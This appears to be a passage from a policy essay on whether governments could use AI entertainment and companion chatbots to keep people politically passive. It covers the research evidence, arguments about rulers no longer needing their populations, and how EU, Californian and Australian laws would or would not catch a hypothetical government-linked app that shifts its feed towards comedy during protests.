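Most documented political uses of AI involve watching people or controlling information. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. It finds features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak human oversight, in both democracies and autocracies. But the study covers only systems used for surveillance,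 predictive policing or information control, so it provides no evidence on whether governments also use AI to entertain people.

Censored chatbots are not evidence that governments use AI to distract people. A chatbot that repeats the party's position on Taiwan is spreading propaganda, even if its tone is friendly. Ball and Hackemann also report attempts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran to intervene in AI models or develop ones that fit the government's politics. These governments evidently care what AI tells people, but that doesn't mean they want it to keep people entertained.

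Shanghai comes closer because it subsidizes AI-made dramas that people watch for pleasure, but promotion and economic growth are more obvious motives than pacification. There is no well-documented case of a government supplying AI entertainment or companions to prevent protest.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether AI entertainment makes people politically passive. Chmel and colleagues measured political participation but studied human creators. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues, and those on companion chatbots, studied AI but focused on people's social lives. One could argue from these findings that AI reduces social contact, which weakens organisations and so leads to fewer protests. Only the first step has experimental support, and the effect is small.

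A direct test would randomly give some people a personalised AI feed or companion for many months, then compare their political knowledge, group membership and protest attendance with those of a control group. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average share who protest and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. To detect a fall from 12% to 10%, they would need

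16 × 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,900

people in each group, more than twelve times as many as Zhao and colleagues had. The answer would matter most in authoritarian countries, where it is also most dangerous to ask people whether they have protested.

### Rulers who no longer need the population

Some writers think AI could change the relationship between rulers and people far more than any new form of entertainment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI did this work, governments would lose a strong reason to respond to what people want. AI surveillance and automated forces could also make protest less effective, leaving people with less power when they needed it more.

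Kulveit and colleagues draw their main historical evidence from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Such states can often ignore demands for a say in government and use their money to keep important groups loyal. The researchers contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, where they think the need for an educated population helped bring about democracy within two generations. On that view, this need created pressure for democracy that was much too strong for Chun's baseball league to offset.

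However, governments can be responsive for reasons other than dependence on their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Democracies also pay pensions to people who no longer work or fight, partly because those people vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could survive but lose much of their meaning if politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out.

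Nobody would have to plan this outcome. Companies would replace workers with AI to save money, governments would adopt it to keep up with their rivals, and people would choose AI companions because they liked them. In the most extreme version, people could have cheap entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters but struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities.

Carvalho is more concerned about a small human elite. He argues that the owners of capital have always needed workers, and that AI and robots could end this dependence. The elite would then have reason to dismantle public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It might even withdraw into what he calls "isolated palace households". He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

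If the elite no longer needed other people, it is unclear why it would entertain them. Fear of revolt is one possible reason. Suppose that a ruler would lose $100 billion if overthrown and faces a 5% chance of it each year. Entertainment that reduced this chance by a fifth would be worth

5% × ⅕ × $100 billion = $1 billion

a year. If AI policing cut the original chance to 0.5%, the same entertainment would be worth only $100 million. A ruler who paid $800 million a year for festivals and stadiums would then stop. But if AI could provide equally effective entertainment for $50 million, the ruler would still buy it. Carvalho's argument therefore threatens expensive benefits, such as food, schools and incomes, much more than cheap amusement.

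Saudi Arabia fits this reasoning only partly. Oil has made its government less dependent on taxpayers, yet it spends heavily on entertainment. However, it still needs its citizens to work and spend. Companies may have no reason to amuse people who lack money, unless someone else pays or the companies want something else, such as data or influence.

Other researchers expect change to come more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. If so, armies, tax offices and courts would probably depend on people for years after AI could do much of the work, and societies would have time to adapt.

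That argument is less reassuring about entertainment. Replacing a tax office requires new laws, procedures and training, while a teenager can start using an AI companion in minutes. People could therefore become absorbed in AI entertainment long before governments stopped needing them. Governments would then still have good reason to keep people content, and far cheaper ways to do it.

### Cheaper politics and weaker control

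AI also lowers the cost of opposing a government. A small group can use it to translate foreign reports, explain a complicated law, draft leaflets and answer questions from new members. A government's critics can buy 27 billion tokens at the same low price as its propagandists. In the opening example, crowding out left 25% of people aware of a grievance, and a protest failed because only 7.5% acted. If AI helped activists raise awareness to 35% of people, and the same share of them acted, 10.5% would take part and the protest would succeed.

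People already commonly use AI to find information. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which seeking information accounted for 24.4% of use, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Most of these questions were probably not about politics, but people who are used to asking a chatbot about everyday matters such as recipes can also ask it about corruption when they have a reason to.

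Whether people get an honest answer from an AI model depends on who controls it. A government can censor large commercial services and make them identify their users. It has less control over models that people download and run on their own computers. Ball and Hackemann note that restrictions added after a model's initial training are fairly shallow, and that people with the right skills can remove or bypass them. Most people will not do so, and activists who used such models would still have to share what they learned with everyone else.

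Abundant entertainment could also make it harder for rulers to get people's attention. People who can ask for the story they want have even less reason than Douyin's users to watch an official video. In quiet years this may suit a government, because its critics lose their audience too. But in a war or an epidemic, the government may need to reach the whole population through channels that people could have stopped watching.

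## Laws and other safeguards

Most laws on digital entertainment restrain companies by limiting how an app may hold people's attention, what a chatbot may do with a child, or who may open an account. But a government that used entertainment to keep people quiet would also write these laws and appoint the regulators. China's measures on AI companions, for example, place strict limits on companies but no comparable limits on the state.

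Such laws therefore work best in countries with independent courts and a free press, where a government is least likely to get away with deliberately pacifying the public. They could still matter there if an elected government, or an owner with political ambitions, began to misuse a popular service while the courts could still stop it. They could also matter if a foreign state controlled an app or a game that people in a democracy use, as Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund now controls Electronic Arts.

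| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | What it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on addictive design | Companies | Crowding out |
| Feeds without profiling | Companies | Distraction aimed at particular people |
| Ban on manipulative AI | Companies and public bodies | Any mechanism, if it causes significant harm |
| Rules for companion chatbots | Companies | Escape effect, mainly among children |
| Minimum age for social media | Companies | Crowding out, loss of civic skill |
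| Media ownership and independence rules | Governments and owners | Timed distraction |
| Limits on official influence over feeds | Governments | Timed distraction |

Some of these rules could also make it harder for people to gather. A law that removes teenagers from a platform reduces the time they spend on it, but it also takes away a place where they can meet and organise.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

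The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies when four conditions are met together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
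- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is hard to use against pacification mainly because of its threshold of harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests. An AI companion that pretended to love a lonely user to obtain their savings would clearly meet the threshold. One that suggested a film on the evening of a demonstration probably would not, because missing a demonstration harms neither health nor finances. Suggesting a film is also unlikely to count as a manipulative technique.

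The ban covers public bodies as well as companies, but the Act exempts AI used only for national security, defence or military purposes. Each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its own public bodies.

Enforcement has just begun. National authorities police the ban, and the Danish digital agency has completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models behind many chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to inspect them, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person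 team* (2026). The first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A team this small is unlikely to look for political uses of entertainment unless someone brings it evidence.

Since 2 December 2026, providers of older generative systems have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The marks could help researchers measure how much of a feed is AI-made, but not find out who ordered that content or why it appeared on a particular day.

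### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to civic discourse, elections, media pluralism and health. This makes the DSA better suited to addressing pacification than the AI Act, because a regulator does not have to show that a particular person was harmed.

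So far the Commission has used these powers against TikTok to protect health and children. In February 2026 it concluded provisionally that infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations made the app addictive. In July it issued findings on the protection of minors, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). The latest findings, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* of 6 November, concern "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. In Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials say that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

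None of these findings is final. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which Stokel-Walker, in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), notes had reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. That would allow a fine of up to

6% × $186 billion ≈ $11 billion.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them. Dittmer argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that real change requires binding design rules instead of quick fixes. Case-by-case enforcement is slow. Nine months after the first findings, the Commission had still not issued a final decision.

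The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the analysis of personal data about the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. Without profiling, a platform cannot easily target entertainment at the people most likely to protest. But the company still decides what goes into the feed, and it could show everyone more comedy.

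AI-generated feeds may also fall outside the DSA. Its rules for platforms cover services that store and spread content at their users' request. If a company generates every video itself, a court might decide that it does not run a platform in this sense.

### Owners and editors in the European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, bars governments from interfering in the editorial decisions of media companies. Public authorities must publish what they spend each year on advertising in the media and on online platforms. Media companies must disclose their owners, including any state body. National authorities must assess whether a media merger would harm pluralism and editorial independence.

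The Act would have been of limited use against the concentration of Italian television in the 1980s. It does not stop politicians from owning media. Nor did an Italian conflict-of-interest law passed in 2004, when Berlusconi was prime minister, which barred ministers from managing companies but let them remain owners. The Act's provision on guaranteeing the independence of individual editorial decisions also covers only companies that provide news and current affairs. Berlusconi's channels had no newscasts at first, so they had no newsroom to protect.

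Because the Act covers programmes and press publications, it probably does not reach a games publisher such as Electronic Arts.

The main advantage of an EU law is that someone outside the country can enforce it. If a member state breaks the law, the Commission can take that state to the EU's Court of Justice. This partly solves the problem of governments policing themselves, but such cases usually take years, and a wave of protests may last only days.

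### California's companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

For adults, the law requires little more than a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law dropped this provision, which was the one most relevant to crowding out and would have protected users of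 all ages.

In September 2026 California adopted Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. Most of it takes effect in July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default limit for minors will be one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change it. Companion chatbots may not express romantic interest in children, discourage them from taking breaks or encourage them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Independent auditors will check compliance.

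Companies must assess five kinds of harm: physical, financial, psychological, privacy-related and discriminatory. An AI companion that steered a 17-year-old away from politics would cause none of these. The time limits might still protect civic skills by accident, but two hours a day is 14 hours a week, far more than China allows minors for online games.

McQue, in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), reports that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions would matter for pacification because a general assistant could amuse and inform people just as a companion chatbot does.

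When a company fails, its users' data can pass to a new owner. In November 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A government-linked buyer could learn from these chats what comforts people and what angers them. Adam's Law bars companies from selling children's personal information collected through a companion, but it had not taken effect by the planned auction date of 1 December, and it does not protect adults.

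### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but there is no penalty for children or parents.

The official evaluation surveyed the same families before the ban and three months after it began. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Internet Retailing's *More than 80 per cent of Aussie kids* reports that more than 80% of children still used at least one of the platforms, partly because people can watch some of them without an account.

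The government reported in July that platforms had closed 5 million accounts. Australia has roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so the fall in the survey represents only about

10.3% × 2 million ≈ 206,000 children.

The survey was earlier and the two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that many children had several accounts or opened new ones. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children left.

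Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a smaller study of 408 adolescents, including some too old for the ban. Daily social media use stayed level at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The ban may have prevented a small increase, though older teenagers might have used social media more anyway.

Children in the official survey used messaging services and online games more often after the ban. This would be a poor result if the aim were to stop entertainment from crowding out news, since games contain less news than social media. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media also rose, from 23.3% to 33.3%. These findings do not show whether children learned more or less about politics.

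The Australian government now plans to double the maximum fines under its under-16 social media law and let the regulator demand evidence of what platforms have done (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*). According to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2026), Parliament is also considering a broader "digital duty of care". The proposal, in the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, would include risk assessments and tools that give users more control.

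### Choice of feed and a place for news

Some reformers want to let users of large platforms choose who ranks their feeds. A newspaper, a charity or a small software company could supply the recommender system. If one provider filled its feed with comedy during protests, users could switch to another.

An experiment during the 2020 American election suggests that letting users choose a feed that shows the newest posts first would have modest effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave this feed to randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for three months. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but also more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge did not measurably change. The researchers switched the feed for them, whereas many people given the choice would never change the default.

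The law could guarantee independent news a place on platforms, regardless of users' choices. Britain already requires the makers of popular smart-TV systems to give public service broadcasters' apps a prominent position. A similar rule could reserve one in every twenty items in a feed for independent news, or make AI assistants link to independent reporting when someone asks about a public event. The European Media Freedom Act generally requires the largest platforms to warn recognised media companies and give them 24 hours to respond before removing their content, but it does not require platforms to recommend that content.

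But people can ignore news even when it is easy to reach, as most of the students in Beijing did at first. Reserving a place for news might achieve little in quiet times. It could matter more in a crisis, when people who usually ignore politics want to know what has happened and a government has the most reason to distract them.

Deciding which news counts as independent is difficult. If a ministry keeps the list of independent outlets, it can give its own broadcaster the place reserved for them.

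### Limits on governments and their suppliers

Disclosure labels could show viewers when the state has paid for entertainment, such as the streaming films and series that the Russian state has helped to fund. But disclosure works only against hidden influence. Roman emperors and the Saudi government wanted people to know who had provided the fun, so a label saying "paid for by the government" could make people more grateful.

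A more direct rule would bar officials from asking companies to change what a recommender system promotes or what an AI model outputs about politics, except through a published legal order. Companies would have to record every request and publish it after a short delay. Many platforms already report how often governments ask them to remove content, but requests to promote other content matter just as much when a government wants to distract the public at a particular time.

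Official influence over platforms is hard to prove, even in a country with strong courts. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected a case about officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts, because the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between that pressure and the treatment of their own posts. Viewers would have even more trouble linking official pressure to the amount of entertainment they were shown, so records of officials' requests to platforms matter more than the right to sue.

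Researchers could find patterns that no single user would notice. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the DSA to study systemic risks. A national regulator in the country where the platform is based decides on these requests. If the company is close to that country's government, the regulator might not decide fairly, although EU law requires it to be independent. Researchers can also work without help from the company or the state by asking users to share their viewing histories, as the American experiment on social media creators did.

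AI companies can refuse some government business. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, prohibits using its models for censorship on behalf of governments or for state influence operations. Neither rule would prevent a government from ordering large amounts of ordinary entertainment, such as romantic comedies. A company could ask government customers to explain such orders, but they could lie, and a government can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Companies can also easily change their rules when a large contract is at stake.

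### A government-linked app during protests

Suppose a state fund in an EU country owns most of a company whose popular app has an AI companion and a feed of AI-generated videos. When protests begin over a corruption scandal, the company raises the share of comedy in the feed from 50% to 58% for ten days. If users mention the protests, the companion responds with sympathy and suggests a game. The app does not give false information, delete anything or tell anyone to stay at home.

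An individual user would have trouble noticing if the share of comedies in their feed rose from 50% to 58%. At a 50% share, someone who watches 100 videos a day would see between 40 and 60 comedies on most days by chance, so 58 would not stand out. But if 1,000 such users shared their histories, researchers would have 100,000 videos a day. If the users' feeds varied independently, chance would usually keep the share between 49.7% and 50.3%, and a rise to 58% would be unmistakable.

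The rise would still not prove that the company had planned it. People may want more comedy when the news is upsetting, and a recommender system would respond automatically. Researchers could compare the city where the protests took place with the rest of the country. If the share of comedy rose to 58% there and to 53% elsewhere, the city's extra increase would be

(58 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 5 percentage points.

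Researchers could remove the influence of users' choices by setting up test accounts in both places that watched every video for the same length of time. If the accounts in the protest city also received more comedy, their own behaviour could not be the reason, though the system might still have learned from other people's clicks nearby. Only internal evidence, such as a change to the ranking software, the companion's hidden instructions or a message from a ministry, could show whether the distraction was deliberate. In China, too, it took leaked emails to reveal how officials had organised distraction.

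| Rule or proposal | Would it catch the app? | Who might notice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | Probably not | National authority, after a complaint | Hidden instructions and proof of significant harm |
| DSA duty to reduce risks | Perhaps, if the app is large enough and counts as a platform | Commission, auditors, researchers | Viewing records and the company's risk assessment |
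| Feed without profiling | No, since it can contain comedy too | Users who compare feeds | Records from both feeds |
| European Media Freedom Act | Perhaps, if the app counts as a media service and officials interfered | Journalists, media regulators | Ownership records and official messages |
| California's companion laws | No, but time limits would reduce children's exposure | Auditors, parents | Records of children's use |
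| Australia's minimum age | No, but under-16s might lose their accounts | Online safety regulator | Age checks and account data |
| Choice of recommender system | No, but users could leave | Users, rival providers | A comparison of feeds |
| Guaranteed place for news | No, but some news would remain | News publishers | Daily counts of news items |
| Disclosure of state funding | It would reveal the money, not the timing | Journalists | Contracts and accounts |
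| Limits on official influence | Yes, if an official asked for the change | Staff, courts | The request itself |
| Researcher access | It would reveal the timing, not the motive | Researchers | Viewing records and ranking logs |
| AI suppliers' own rules | Probably not | The supplier of the model | The customer's instructions to the model |

The European and American rules would not all apply to one app in one place, but the table shows what each rule would do if it applied. The best combination is researcher access, which could reveal the change, and a ban on secret official requests, which would make it illegal. Protecting employees who report such requests would also help, because employees are the most likely to see the evidence.

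Even this combination would fail if a manager whose job depends on the state fund added the comedies without being asked. Nobody would have broken a rule about official requests, and the viewing records would look the same. The DSA's duty to reduce risks is more promising here because it applies regardless of the company's motive.

If the same app belonged to an authoritarian government, the only evidence would probably be leaked documents and viewing histories collected by exiles. Democracies could still restrict the app at home, but that would not help the people it was meant to keep quiet.

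### Objections and replies

Adults have a right to spend their evenings on comedies, and it is paternalistic for a government to push them towards news. This is a strong objection to limits on adults' viewing time, but it has little force against a record of official requests or access for researchers, because neither restricts what people can watch.

Whether to restrict children's social media use depends partly on how strong the evidence of harm is. Bilston, Brown and colleagues note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026) that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. But a general rule can help families who wanted to set limits and felt unable to do so alone. After Australia's ban, the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%,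 according to the eSafety Commissioner.

**Free expression.** In September 2026 California enacted a law requiring platforms to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or exclude those users. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the law's definition is so broad that it amounts to a ban and cuts young people off from essential information. In November a rights group and Reddit made a similar argument in Australia's highest court, challenging the country's minimum age for social media as a limit on political communication. The government replied that the burden was "indirect in nature and modest in extent", according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). A ruling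 is probably months away.

The Australian argument is relevant to pacification because a law meant to free children from distraction could also remove them from political debate. One of the teenagers who first brought the case said the government was trying to control what future voters see (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). There is no good evidence that this was the government's motive, but the law could still have that effect. Rules on particular features, such as autoplay, are a better compromise because they leave political content in place.

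Companies also have free-speech rights, especially in the United States. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that a technology trade group is challenging compulsory mental health warnings, arguing that they make platforms a "mouthpiece" for the government. A law requiring platforms to carry news would face the same challenge, and American courts might well strike it down. A requirement to disclose facts about ownership is easier to defend than one to carry someone else's articles.

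**Identity checks.** A platform has to check adults' ages too in order to tell which users are children. If it also learns their names, the state can find out who watched a banned video or joined a protest group, and people may become afraid to organise online. To reduce this risk, Australia bars platforms from insisting on government identity documents, but weaker checks are one reason so many children have kept their accounts.

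California's system reveals less, because a phone's operating system will tell an app only which of four age ranges the user belongs to (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Web browsers may not provide this signal, so proposed rules would also allow facial analysis, identity documents, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. The cryptographic methods best answer the objection, provided nobody keeps a record linking the check to the account.

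If a law lets the government promote "trustworthy" news, a later government can use it to promote the ruling party. China's rule that platforms must give priority to "high-quality" short dramas in their recommendations carries the same risk. Independent regulators, judicial review, and laws that expire unless renewed by parliament reduce this risk, but a government with a large enough majority can remove each of these safeguards.

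The type of power a law gives the government matters more. If a law lets the government rank news or approve entertainment, a later government can use that power from its first day in office. A law that requires officials to publish their requests to platforms gives a later government no new control over what people watch, and that government would have to repeal the law publicly to escape it.
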